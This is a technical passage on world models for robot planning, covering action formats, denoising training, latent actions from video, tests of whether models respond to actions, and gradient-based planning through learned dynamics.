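The choice of action coordinates matters as well as how the action enters the model. A command to a robot arm can specify joint angles or the position and orientation of the gripper. The same change in a joint angle moves the gripper in different directions depending on the arm's posture, so a model that takes joint commands has to learn the arm's geometry. With gripper coordinates, the robot's controller handles the geometry and different arms can share one format, as they do in RoboNet. Chen and colleagues use gripper displacements to combine simulated and real data.

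The motion that a gripper command produces in the image also depends on the camera. When Terver and colleagues applied their DROID model to Robocasa, it predicted the arm too far to the left in every reaching episode. They attribute the error to a mismatch in camera or action calibration.

### Absolute or relative commands

An absolute command names a target position, and a relative command gives an offset from the robot's current position. Given the current state $s_t$, either one determines the other, since $a_{\text{rel}} = a_{\text{abs}} - s_t$. A trained network doesn't automatically convert between them. In *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, Karim and Chlon (2026) trained a latent predictor on absolute joint targets for a two-armed robot, then gave it the same movements written as offsets. When they used its prediction to pick out the true future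 from 384 candidates, the true future's average rank worsened from 6 to 62. When they used the model to choose the action that leads to a given goal, its accuracy fell from 53 to 15 per cent.

The network had never seen offsets in training, so some failure was to be expected. Training on both formats brought the rank back to 6 and the accuracy with offsets to 40 per cent. On Push-T, training on both did not help. The model was already weak there, with an average rank of 66 in its own format and 170 in the other, compared with about 192 for random guessing. Anyone who combines datasets should therefore convert the actions to one format first.

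The format also changes the gradient of a plan. Suppose that a robot always reaches its commanded position within one step. With absolute commands, its final position is simply the last command, $x_H = a_{H-1}$, and the derivative with respect to every earlier command is zero. If each command is instead an offset from the position before it,

$$x_H = x_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} a_t,$$

and every derivative is 1. A gradient step on offsets spreads the movement over the whole plan. A gradient step on absolute targets changes only the last one, and may call for a final jump that the real robot cannot make.

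### Normalisation and several commands per step

Most designers subtract the average from each action component and divide by its standard deviation, so that a component measured in metres and one measured in degrees have similar ranges. The planner then searches over normalised actions and converts the result before execution. This too alters gradient planning. Write a component as $a = m + \rho\tilde a$, where $m$ is the average, $\rho$ the standard deviation and $\tilde a$ the normalised value. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on $\tilde a$ changes the real action by

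$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\rho^2\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial a},$$

where $C$ is the planning cost. If two components have equal derivatives and one varied ten times as much in the training data, that component moves a hundred times as far.

Robots often receive commands much faster than a model needs to predict images. DINO-WM skips frames and joins the commands in between into one longer action. In Push-T, each command has two numbers and each model step covers five commands, so an action has the 10 numbers mentioned earlier. A plan of 30 commands needs only six predictions, which gives errors fewer chances to build up, although the planner must still choose 60 numbers.

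Averaging several commands into one would shrink the search, but it loses detail. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, measured the loss in CALVIN, a set of simulated table-top tasks. Replaying the recorded actions at the original 30 commands per second completed 82 per cent of the tasks, compared with 68 per cent at their planner's 10 per second, with each movement divided into three equal parts. The replays used no model, so a planner with a perfect model could lose tasks in the same way.

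### Predictors trained by removing noise

The predictors described so far learn to output the next latent state directly. Others learn by removing noise, as image generators do. During training, the target $x$ is the latent state of a future frame, and the network receives a noisy copy of it,

$$x_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\,\epsilon,$$

together with the past frames and the actions. Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and $\bar\alpha_\tau$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $\tau$ rises. The network has to recover $x$. Hu and colleagues show that at low noise it learns almost nothing about the actions, because the noisy copy already gives away the answer.

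Their argument uses a simple case. Suppose that the past and the actions determine the future up to a Gaussian spread, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, and that the actions affect only $\mu$. Dividing the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}$ gives

$$z = x + \sqrt{s}\,\epsilon, \qquad s = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}{\bar\alpha_\tau}.$$

The network now has two sources of information about $x$. The noisy copy $z$ has an error variance of $s$, and the mean $\mu$ has an error variance of $\sigma^2$. The best estimate gives more weight to the more accurate one:

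$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid z] = (1-\omega)\,z + \omega\,\mu, \qquad \omega = \frac{s}{\sigma^2+s}.$$

If the network uses this formula with an imperfect estimate $\hat\mu$, its output is off by $\omega(\hat\mu-\mu)$. The expected loss and its gradient are therefore

$$L = L_{\min} + \omega^2\|\hat\mu-\mu\|^2, \qquad \nabla_{\hat\mu} L = 2\omega^2(\hat\mu-\mu).$$

The factor $\omega^2$ sets how strongly a mistake about the actions affects training. At low noise it is close to zero.

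Many denoising models predict the noise $\epsilon$ instead of the clean target. That loss equals the first one divided by $s$, so the factor becomes $\omega^2/s$. For $\sigma^2 = 1$ the two factors are:

| Noise relative to signal, $s$ | Predicting the clean target | Predicting the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Predicting the noise also suppresses the signal at high noise, where the noisy copy is useless and the actions matter most, so Hu and colleagues train their network to predict the clean target. They draw half of each batch from the top 30 per cent of noise levels and the other half from all levels, so about 65 per cent of the training examples have high noise. The rest keep the network accurate at low noise, which is necessary for generating samples.

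The noise level that counts as low depends on $\sigma$. If the actions determine the future almost exactly, $\sigma$ is small and the formula gives a useful signal even at fairly low noise. But the formula assumes that the network already gives $\mu$ the right weight. Early in training, the network hasn't learned what the actions do, so the noisy copy is more useful to it than $\mu$ over a wider range of noise levels.

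Hu and colleagues tested the remedy on Push-T. Their planner adds noise to the latent state of the goal and measures the network's error in restoring it under each candidate plan. The error should be lower for plans that lead to the goal. They compared this restoration error with the true distance between each plan's outcome and the goal. The rank correlation was between 0.06 and 0.25 with noise prediction and uniformly drawn noise levels, and 0.95 with the new loss and schedule. The same planner later controlled a real robot arm. They changed the loss and the schedule together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

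Chen and colleagues also use the high-noise end to strengthen the effect of actions. They take two recordings that start from the same observation but contain different actions, and give the network the same pure noise for both, so that only the actions differ between the two inputs. An extra loss trains the network to make the difference between its two predictions match the difference between the two real futures.

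### Latent actions from unlabelled video

All these methods need recordings with known actions, which most video lacks. A latent-action model infers a substitute from the frames. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, train two networks together on a large collection of YouTube videos. The first, an inverse dynamics model $g$, sees the present and next latent states, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, and produces a latent action. The second, the world model $p$, uses that latent action to predict the next state:

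$$u_t = g(s_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = p(s_{0:t}, u_t).$$

Here $u_t$ is a 128-dimensional vector that enters the world model through zero-initialised AdaLN. Training minimises the difference between the prediction $\hat s_{t+1}$ and its target $s_{t+1}$.

The latent action $u_t$ could contain a compressed copy of the next state. Prediction would then be excellent, but the latent action would be useless for planning because a planner doesn't have the next frame. Garrido and colleagues compare three ways to limit the information in $u_t$. The first penalises large entries so that most stay near zero, with further terms that stop the network from evading the penalty. The second adds noise and keeps the latent actions close to a standard Gaussian, so that the network can't make the noise negligible by using large values. The third, common in earlier work, replaces each latent action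 with the nearest entry in a fixed-size learned list.

The first two methods let the researchers adjust how much information the latent action can carry, and at suitable settings it could represent a man walking into the scene. The learned list could not represent this, and its prediction error stayed close to that of a model with no latent action. But a latent action that carries more information is harder to identify when the next frame is unknown, so the lowest prediction error is not the best target.

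To use the model on a robot, Garrido and colleagues train a small network, the controller, that turns known commands into latent actions. This requires some labelled data, but the world model itself never trains on robot commands. They report planning results on manipulation and navigation close to those of models trained with real action labels. Because people and robots in the videos have different bodies, the latent actions mostly describe changes at particular places in the camera's view. The same command can therefore correspond to different latent actions when the gripper appears in different places, and the controller needs the current state $s$ as well as the command $a$. With a controller $c(a,s)$, the effect of a real command follows from the chain rule:

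$$\frac{\partial \hat s'}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial p}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial a},$$

where $\hat s'$ is the predicted next state. A planner can thus adjust real commands by gradient, provided that both networks have accurate derivatives. It could also optimise the latent actions directly, but it might then choose one that no robot command can produce, such as a person entering the room to move the object.

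## Collecting data and testing whether the model obeys its actions

A model can predict every transition in its training data correctly and still be wrong about what its actions do. As in the example from Proctor and colleagues, this can happen when a controller computes the input from the state. If a controller always chooses $u = -x$ for the system $x' = 0.9x + 0.5u$, the recording follows $x' = 0.4x$, and every model $x' = ax + bu$ with $a - b = 0.4$ fits it perfectly. Three such models give very different results when a planner uses them to move the state from 1 to 2:

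| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Input the planner chooses | Where the real system goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Ignores the input | 0.4 | 0 | none has any effect | – |
| Reversed | 0.2 | −0.2 | −9 | −3.6 |

The recording has to contain similar states with different actions. More data without this variation would not help, and neither would a larger network.

### Demonstrations, noise and random exploration

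Demonstrations come close to the case $u = -x$, because an expert chooses each action from what it sees. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, write the transitions in such data as

$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da,$$

where $T$ is the real dynamics and $\pi$ is the expert's way of choosing actions. Where the expert always acts alike, a network can learn $T^{\pi}$ and ignore the action at no cost in training error. To look for this in trained models, they held the state fixed and replaced the recorded action with others. In all four environments the predictions changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was most regular.

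They then tested the Push-T models on a new task, Avoid-T, in which the agent has to move around the block. Each position and each action was familiar from training, but many of the combinations were rare, and planning got worse. The image encoder caused part of the decline, since predictors given the true positions still planned well on Avoid-T. Tasks with new kinds of contact were harder even with true positions, and rollout error on those tasks often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

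Adding noise to the demonstrations helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. Let $u = -x + e$, where $e$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared error of a model is then

$$L = (a-b-0.4)^2\,\overline{x^2} + (b-0.5)^2\sigma^2,$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the average squared state. Only the correct model now has zero error. But if $\overline{x^2}$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the model that ignores the input has an error of just 0.0025 and explains 98.5 per cent of the variation in $x'$. Its fault is easy to miss in a total score.

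When actions are random and independent of the state, the error becomes $(a-0.9)^2\,\overline{x^2} + (b-0.5)^2\,\overline{u^2}$, so the data determine each coefficient separately. Random collection, which supplied much of RoboNet, has this advantage, but an arm moving at random seldom touches anything in a useful way, so the data may contain little information about grasping or pushing.

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, compared three ways to collect 100,000 interactions. They retrained only the dynamics part of an existing world model and tested it on pushing a cube and inserting a peg. Data from a uniform grid over the workspace gave the worst results, probably because the samples were too sparse. Plain and noisy demonstrations led to similar errors in the predicted state, but with noisy demonstrations the model predicted the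 effect of a changed action more accurately, by about 16 per cent for the cube and 48 per cent for the peg.

Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit in six robot video models. They added perturbed demonstrations, demonstrations replayed from other starting states, actions from learned policies, and samples from the whole feasible range. All six models then followed actions more accurately. In a separate comparison on ten tasks, the broader data cut the error in the gripper's path by 35 per cent while a standard measure of pixel accuracy got slightly worse.

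### One-step and multi-step training

One-step training gives the model a real state and action and penalises the error in its predicted next state. Multi-step training feeds each predicted state back into the model, as a planner does, and penalises the errors along the whole rollout.

Suppose a model has learned $a = 0.95$ instead of 0.9. Starting from 1 with no input, it is off by 0.05 after one step and by 0.25 after ten. One-step training penalises only the first error. It also never gives the network its own slightly wrong or blurred predictions as input, so the network may handle them badly in a rollout. Multi-step training addresses both problems, at least up to the horizon used in training.

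Training on multi-step predictions requires a longer computation and more memory. If the future is partly unpredictable, a squared error over many steps also favours a blurred average of the possible outcomes. A loss on the final state alone can hide errors that cancel. For example, if the true dynamics without input are $x' = 0.9x$, the model $x' = -0.9x$ predicts the state perfectly after two steps but gets the sign wrong after one. Summing the error over all steps prevents this.

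Longer rollouts do not solve the problem of $u = -x$. If $a - b = 0.4$, the first prediction is exact, so the second starts from the right state and is also exact, and so on. All three models in the table therefore fit the recording at every horizon.

Low error over a long rollout is weak evidence that a model uses its actions. In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Subramanian (2026) trained four pairs of one-step latent models on simulated soft objects, giving the actions to only one model in each pair. After ten steps, the model without actions had the lower error in two of the four pairs.

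### Changing the actions

The simplest test needs only the model and some recordings. A developer replaces the recorded action with zero, or with an action from another recording, and checks whether the prediction changes. *GreenWAM* (2026) applies this test to videos of real robots by multiplying the commanded displacement by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Compared with the video generated under the recorded command, the video had less than a fifth of the motion at 0 and about a quarter more at 1.5.

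*UWM-JEPA* (2026) compares two models that predict the direction of a future velocity, one of which fails to respond to its actions. The first model was right 77 per cent of the time with the correct actions, 68.5 per cent with shuffled ones and about 64 per cent with wrong ones. The second scored 53 per cent whatever the actions were, because it gave the same answer for all 500 examples and that answer happened to be right for 265 of them.

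A model can be correct to predict the same image after different actions. Subramanian copied the full state of the simulator and executed two different actions from it. In 41.5 per cent of cases, the particles moved differently but the next images were identical. But even in the 579 cases with the most visible differences, the median squared change in the prediction was only 0.5 per cent of the squared change in the encoded real outcome in one training run, and 2.2 per cent in another. Changing the latent state by an equivalent amount had a far larger effect on the prediction, so the weakness was specific to the action.

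A prediction may change with the action and still be wrong. The reversed model passes a shuffle test because shuffling the actions changes its predictions and makes them fit the recorded outcomes less well. *UniAction* (2026) also tests direction by keeping the first frame and text prompt fixed, reversing or rotating a force, and scoring whether the motion in the video changes accordingly.

### Comparing predictions with real outcomes

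A stricter test executes both actions from the same state. Gaggar and colleagues add a small change $\delta u$ to the action and compare the predicted change in the outcome, $\hat\Delta$, with the true change, $\Delta$:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{\|\hat\Delta - \Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

The correct model scores 0, the model that ignores the input scores 1, and the reversed model scores 1.4. The score almost directly tests the derivative that a gradient-based planner uses, but Gaggar and colleagues have not yet established how well it predicts planning success. The test also requires restoring the exact starting state, which in practice requires a simulator.

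Chen and colleagues replayed 1,750 action sequences in a simulator of two-armed robots. A separate network estimated the gripper's path from the real and generated videos, and its position error averaged about 3 millimetres on the real ones. For the six models trained only on demonstrations, the path error rose by the equivalent of 10 to 35 millimetres when the actions departed from the demonstrations. The share of visibly broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points.

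*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) warns that a model can show plausible arm motion but be wrong about whether the gripper touches an object or whether the object moves. It therefore also compares robot policies' success rates inside the model with their real success rates.

### Recovering the action from the video

If a predicted video reflects the action, another network should be able to infer the action from the frames. Serra Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Action-conditioned Benchmarking of Robotic Video Prediction Models*. They used BAIR, an existing dataset of 43,520 random robot-arm movements, so the test needed no new robot time. They generated videos with each model and trained a small network to infer the gripper's displacement from each pair of neighbouring frames.

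The table compares the results with Fréchet video distance (FVD), which measures how far the features of generated videos differ from those of real ones. An $R^2$ of 1 means the network recovered the displacements perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than guessing their average.

| Source of the frames | Uses actions | FVD (lower is better) | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDNA | yes | 943.5 | 0.43 |
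| SAVP | yes | 738.3 | 0.60 |
| SVG-LP | no | 728.2 | −0.06 |
| SV2P | yes | 691.1 | 0.87 |
| SAVP-VAE | yes | 409.8 | 0.84 |
| Real video | – | 0 | 0.82 |

SVG-LP and SV2P have similar FVD scores, but the frames from SVG-LP contain no usable information about the commanded action. SAVP adds an adversarial loss to SAVP-VAE to make its images more realistic, but both its scores are worse than SAVP-VAE's. The two best models score better than real video, perhaps because a blurred background makes the arm easier to follow.

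The test can miss a consistent error because Serra Nunes and colleagues trained a new inference network for each model. A network trained on the reversed model's predictions could learn $u = (0.2x - x')/0.2$ and recover every action perfectly. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using one network for all models and comparing the result with the true path.

### Ranking candidate plans

A planner needs to know which action sequence is better. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) tests this directly:

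1. Choose a starting state and a goal.
2. Draw 64 action sequences from CEM's initial distribution.
3. Compute each sequence's predicted cost with the model.
4. Execute each sequence in the simulator and compute its true cost.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.
6. Average the result over 30 pairs of starts and goals.

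In a similar test on 30 scenes, *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.02 for a plain LeWorldModel and 0.84 after adding a training loss for recovering actions from latent states. When the actions in that loss were shuffled, the correlation was 0.00. On a harder version of the task, the model trained with the added loss reached a correlation of only 0.12. Random plans there moved the object by a median of 2.6 pixels, so the plans differed little in outcome and were hard to rank.

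A bad ranking can come from the predictions or from the cost. *CARE-WM* (2026) separates them by encoding the real outcome of each plan. Let $\hat C$ be the predicted latent cost, $C$ the latent cost of the real outcome and $J$ the true task cost. The correlation between $\hat C$ and $C$ tests the rollout, and the correlation between $C$ and $J$ tests whether latent distance is a good measure of success. If $\epsilon$ is the squared error of the final latent state, then

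$$|\hat C - C| \le \epsilon + 2\sqrt{\epsilon C}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the ranking of two plans could reverse if their real latent costs were 4 and 4.5, but not if they were 4 and 5.

CEM has to separate close competitors in its last rounds, so *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* repeats the test at the middle and end of the search. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) instead measures how bad the model's mistakes are. It executes all the candidates and scores the model's first choice on a scale where 0 is the best candidate and 1 is a random pick.

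Ranking is the right test for CEM, which uses only the order of the candidates. It is less conclusive for a gradient-based planner, because a model can rank widely spaced plans correctly and still have the wrong slope around each of them.

### Running the planner: VP2

The most resource-intensive test is to plan with the model and count successes. Tian, Finn and Wu (2023) built a standard version of this test, VP2, in *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*. Its 310 task instances fall into 11 categories, and each instance has a starting state and a goal image. In four categories a simulated arm pushes objects across a table, and in the other seven it presses buttons, opens a slide or drawer, or pushes blocks off a desk. The training data come from scripted movements with added noise.

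Everything except the video model stays fixed. An MPPI planner samples 200 action sequences, or 800 for the slide and drawer, and the model predicts ten frames for each. The planner compares these frames with the goal image, and on the desk tasks also uses a network trained to recognise success. It then executes one action and plans again. Tian and colleagues also ran the planner with the simulator in place of the learned model, to show how well it would perform with a perfect model.

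They trained two video models, FitVid and SVG', with pixel error alone and with a perceptual loss at two weights. That loss compares image features that correspond better to human judgements of similarity. Two of the tasks gave opposite results:

| Model and weight of perceptual loss | Open slide: FVD | Open slide: success | Block off desk: FVD | Block off desk: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG', 0 | 22.5 | 58% | 18.3 | 47% |
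| SVG', 1 | 4.9 | 10% | 11.0 | 68% |
| SVG', 10 | 22.6 | 10% | 18.9 | 20% |
| FitVid, 0 | 15.1 | 38% | 20.5 | 50% |
| FitVid, 1 | 10.2 | 36% | 9.8 | 75% |
| FitVid, 10 | 9.8 | 13% | 7.3 | 83% |

On the slide task, a perceptual loss of weight 1 improved SVG's FVD from 22.5 to 4.9, but its success rate fell from 58 to 10 per cent. On the block task, better FVD generally came with higher success. Other image scores were no more dependable. SSIM, which compares local image structure, got slightly worse as SVG's success fell on the slide task, but it also got worse as FitVid's success rose on the block task. Tian and colleagues show one sharp prediction in which the slide moves on its own, and a planner can't choose good actions if the slide appears to open whatever the arm does.

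Larger models brought no clear gain on the pushing tasks, and the benefit of more data soon levelled off, possibly because the scripted actions were too similar. Penalising plans on which four models disagreed helped slightly on one of three tasks. Tian and colleagues also tried other planners with SVG' on the pushing tasks. MPPI succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, CEM with added gradient steps 87 per cent, and L-BFGS, a purely gradient-based method, 48 per cent. In these initial experiments, access to gradients did not guarantee better plans.

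### Evidence since VP2

Later benchmarks support the warning about visual quality. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets agents use video models to choose actions, observe the result and choose again. In a task where the agent moves around to identify a partly hidden object, success correlated more closely with how well the models followed commands than with how good their images looked. Training one video generator, Wan2.1, on actions and their outcomes raised its success rate from 58.3 to 62.6 per cent. The paper measured how well models followed commands by the perceptual similarity between predicted and real outcomes, so an image score can be informative if it compares a prediction with what actually happened.

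The gains on robot manipulation depended on the policy that proposed the actions. The best video model raised a vision-language policy's success rate from 44.5 to 46.5 per cent, a difference of four episodes in 200, and a weaker policy's from 24 to 44.7 per cent. *WorldArena* (2026) found that the commercial video models with the best visual scores had only limited advantages on robot-specific measures.

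Other results show that prediction quality and planning can improve together. *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models* (2025) tested a new training method on VP2 and reports that the method's more accurate simulations led to better planning on the easier tasks. All the methods did poorly on several harder ones. Nam and colleagues found that rollout error and planning success were more closely related in tasks with contact than in free movement, where many paths lead to the goal and a planner needs only one.

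Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated one reason for the mismatch in a small grid world where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door. Only six of the twelve numbers in the state mattered for this task. Two models had total errors within 1 per cent of each other, but one succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes and the other in 37 per cent, because the second model's errors affected the numbers that mattered. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers. Most of these models were the true dynamics with artificial noise added, and Wang and colleagues knew which numbers mattered because they had designed the world. Their attempt to estimate relevance from a learned model failed, and the relevant numbers changed with the task.

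## Computing the gradient of a plan and running the planner

In shooting, the planner varies only the actions $u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}$ and obtains the states by rollout from $x_0$, so the problem is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} C(x_H), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t),$$

where $x_t$ may be a physical state or a latent one and $C$ is the planning cost. A gradient-based planner needs the derivative of $C$ with respect to every action. The last action changes $x_H$ directly. The first action changes $x_1$, which changes $x_2$, and so on to the end of the rollout, and the chain rule has to follow that whole path.

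### The backward recursion

Two matrices describe how the model responds to small changes around the current plan. The state Jacobian $A_t = \partial f/\partial x_t$ contains the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state, and the action Jacobian $B_t = \partial f/\partial u_t$ contains the derivatives of the next state with respect to the action. In a linear model these are the constant matrices $A$ and $B$, but in a neural network they change with the state and the action.

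Let $\lambda_t$ be the derivative of the cost with respect to the state $x_t$. The planner starts at the end of the rollout and works backwards:

$$\lambda_H = \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_H}, \qquad \lambda_t = A_t^\top \lambda_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial u_t} = B_t^\top \lambda_{t+1}.$$

Written out for a single action, this is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial u_t} = B_t^\top A_{t+1}^\top A_{t+2}^\top \cdots A_{H-1}^\top \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_H}.$$

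The derivative for the first action contains a product of $H-1$ state Jacobians, which can explode or vanish over a long horizon. If the cost also includes intermediate states or actions, the planner adds the derivative of each term at the step where it occurs.

The method is older than learned models. *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions* (2017) traces it to Kelley and Dreyfus in the early 1960s. Kelley studied optimal flight paths.

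Take the system $x' = 0.9x + 0.5u$ again, with a start at 0, a goal of 1, a horizon of three steps and the cost $(x_3 - 1)^2$. With all actions at zero, the rollout stays at 0. Every $A_t$ is 0.9 and every $B_t$ is 0.5, so the backward pass gives:

| Action | $\lambda_{t+1}$ | Derivative, $0.5\lambda_{t+1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u_2$ | 2 × (0 − 1) = −2 | −1 |
| $u_1$ | 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 | −0.9 |
| $u_0$ | 0.9 × (−1.8) = −1.62 | −0.81 |

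The gradient is (−0.81, −0.9, −1). The last action has the largest effect because the state decays over time, which weakens the effect of earlier actions. A gradient step of size 0.3 changes the actions to 0.243, 0.27 and 0.3, and moves the predicted end point from 0 to about 0.37. Each further step removes 37 per cent of the remaining error, so after ten steps the end point is 0.99. A step size of 0.81 would reach the goal in one step. Above 1.62, each step would overshoot the goal by more than the error it corrects, so the plan would get steadily worse.

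### The algorithm and its cost

Inside an MPC loop, the planner runs as follows:

1. Encode the current observation and, if there is one, the goal image.
2. Choose a starting plan.
3. Roll the plan out through the model and store what the backward pass will need.
4. Compute the cost and its derivative with respect to the predicted states.
5. Run the recursion backwards to obtain the derivative for every action.
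6. Change the actions against the gradient and bring them back within their limits.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the search stops.
8. Execute the first action or actions, observe the result and return to step 1.

Automatic differentiation computes the product $A_t^\top\lambda_{t+1}$ directly, with roughly as much computation as one more model evaluation. It does not build the state Jacobian $A_t$, which would have about 9.7 billion entries for a latent state with 98,304 numbers. It also takes much less computation than estimating the gradient by changing one action value at a time. For a Push-T plan with five model steps of 10 numbers each, that method would need 51 rollouts, while automatic differentiation gives all 50 derivatives from one rollout and one backward pass.

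Memory is often the tighter limit, because the backward pass uses the intermediate results of every network layer at every time step. In *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators*, Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022) compute gradients through rollouts of up to 300 steps, which produce too many intermediate results to keep in memory. They therefore use gradient checkpointing, which stores only the state at the start of each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Computing a gradient this way takes about three times as long as a plain rollout.

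The steps of a rollout must run in sequence, and so must the updates to the plan. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) make 100 updates to a plan of five model steps, which takes 500 predictions and 500 backward steps in sequence. Their CEM planner uses 30 rounds of 300 candidates, or 45,000 predictions, but the candidates in each round can run in parallel. With their large image model on one GPU, gradient planning took from seconds to a couple of minutes per plan, depending on the number of updates, while CEM took from a few minutes to more than half an hour.

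Using fewer model evaluations may not save time when the model is small. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses 15 model evaluations per decision, while its MPPI baseline uses 9,216. Yet on a simulated two-link pendulum, the two planners took almost the same time, about 18 and 19 milliseconds, probably because the GPU evaluates MPPI's 512 candidates in parallel.

### Choices that affect the search

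The starting plan can be all zeros, random numbers, the previous plan or a proposal from a policy (a network that turns states into actions). The choice matters because gradient descent only improves the plan it is given. Spieler and Behnke normally start from five rollouts of a policy and take a single gradient step on each. When they used 512 random starts and five steps instead, the score fell only from 596 to 554 on a pendulum task, but from 531 to 7 on a task where a simulated humanoid has to run.

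Planners usually guard against a bad starting plan by optimizing from several at once. The gradient planner in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for world-model research, updates a batch of plans independently and returns the one with the lowest predicted cost. Extra starting plans add little time while the GPU has spare capacity, but each one increases memory use.

Within an MPC loop, the unused part of the previous plan is usually a good start, and the planner fills the empty place at the end, for instance by repeating the last action. Spieler and Behnke mix this old plan with the policy's new proposal:

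$$u^{\text{start}} = r\,u^{\text{old}} + (1-r)\,u^{\text{policy}},$$

where $r$ sets the influence of the old plan. Reuse spreads one optimisation over several decisions, so each decision needs fewer gradient steps. It can also keep the planner near an old plan that no longer suits the situation.

Most planners update the actions with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each component's gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step, every action therefore moves by the learning rate. With a rate of 0.3, the three actions in the example would all become 0.3 and the end point would be 0.41. Adam's steps do not at first reflect how much more effective one action is than another, but they also do not depend on the scale of the cost, which makes it easier to use one learning rate for several tasks. Adam also reduces the effect of normalisation. A component that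 varied ten times as much as another in the training data moves ten times as far on Adam's first step, instead of a hundred times as far with plain gradient descent.

Agrawal and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.2. Allen and colleagues use rates of 0.005 to 0.01 and, in some tasks, cap the size of the gradient to remove rare spikes. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaces the fixed update rule with a learned one that takes the plan's predicted value and its action gradient as input.

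The planner should enforce action limits during the search. Suppose no action in the example may exceed 0.75. Without limits, gradient descent from zero ends at 0.66, 0.73 and 0.81. Clipping that finished plan leaves the end point at 0.97, which misses the goal. If the planner clips after every small step instead, the last two actions stop at 0.75, the first rises to 0.71, and the plan reaches the goal. The planner can also optimise an unrestricted number $v$ and set $u = u_{\max}\tanh v$, which always keeps the action within the limit but gives almost no gradient near it. For other constraints, such as a safety distance, *stable-worldmodel* adds penalties to the cost and increases them while the plans still violate the constraint.

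A planner can stop when the cost stops falling, but most run a fixed number of optimization steps because a robot needs its command on time. Spieler and Behnke found that extra steps or a longer horizon worsened performance on some tasks, and suggest that an inaccurate model may be the reason. Stopping early does less harm when the robot executes little of each plan. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, execute one of the five planned actions before they search again.

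### What the planner can minimise

The gradient is useful only if small changes in the prediction change the cost. Pixel error often does not meet this condition, even though it is differentiable. Suppose the predicted image shows a white square of 100 pixels on a black background, and the goal image shows the same square 50 pixels to the right. The two images differ in 200 pixels. Moving the predicted square one pixel to the right leaves that number unchanged, so the gradient is zero until the squares overlap. A sampling planner has the same difficulty with small movements, but one of its larger random movements may produce an overlap.

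Distance in a latent space can avoid this, provided that the encoder represents position in a way that changes smoothly. Agrawal and colleagues also count the distance at intermediate steps:

$$C = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\|\hat z_t - z_g\|^2,$$

where $\hat z_t$ is a predicted latent state, $z_g$ is the encoded goal and the weights $w_t$ either double or halve from one step to the next. For two navigation tasks, later states did better with more weight, and over five steps the final state gets just over half of the total. For Push-T the opposite worked better, and the first predicted state gets just over half. The intermediate terms give early actions a more direct gradient, but they also penalise detours. As Psenka and colleagues point out, a successful trajectory often has to move away from the goal before it can reach it.

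When the task has rewards instead of a goal image, the world model can learn to predict them. The planner then maximises

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R(z_t,u_t) + \gamma^H Q(z_H,u_H),$$

where $R$ is the predicted reward and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The value $Q$ is a learned estimate of all the reward that follows after the horizon. It lets Spieler and Behnke plan only three steps ahead. But the planner now follows the derivatives of the reward and value networks as well as those of the dynamics model, and each can be wrong in places that the training data did not cover. Spieler and Behnke therefore subtract a small penalty where several value networks disagree.

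### Discrete actions

A game controller may allow only "left" or "right", and there is no small change from one to the other. *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions* replaces the choice with a set of weights that sum to 1,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp v_i}{\sum_j \exp v_j},$$

and the planner adjusts the numbers $v_i$ by gradient. *stable-worldmodel* instead changes the weights directly and moves them to the nearest valid set after each step. In both cases the model receives a mixture of actions during the search, and the planner has to choose a real action at the end.

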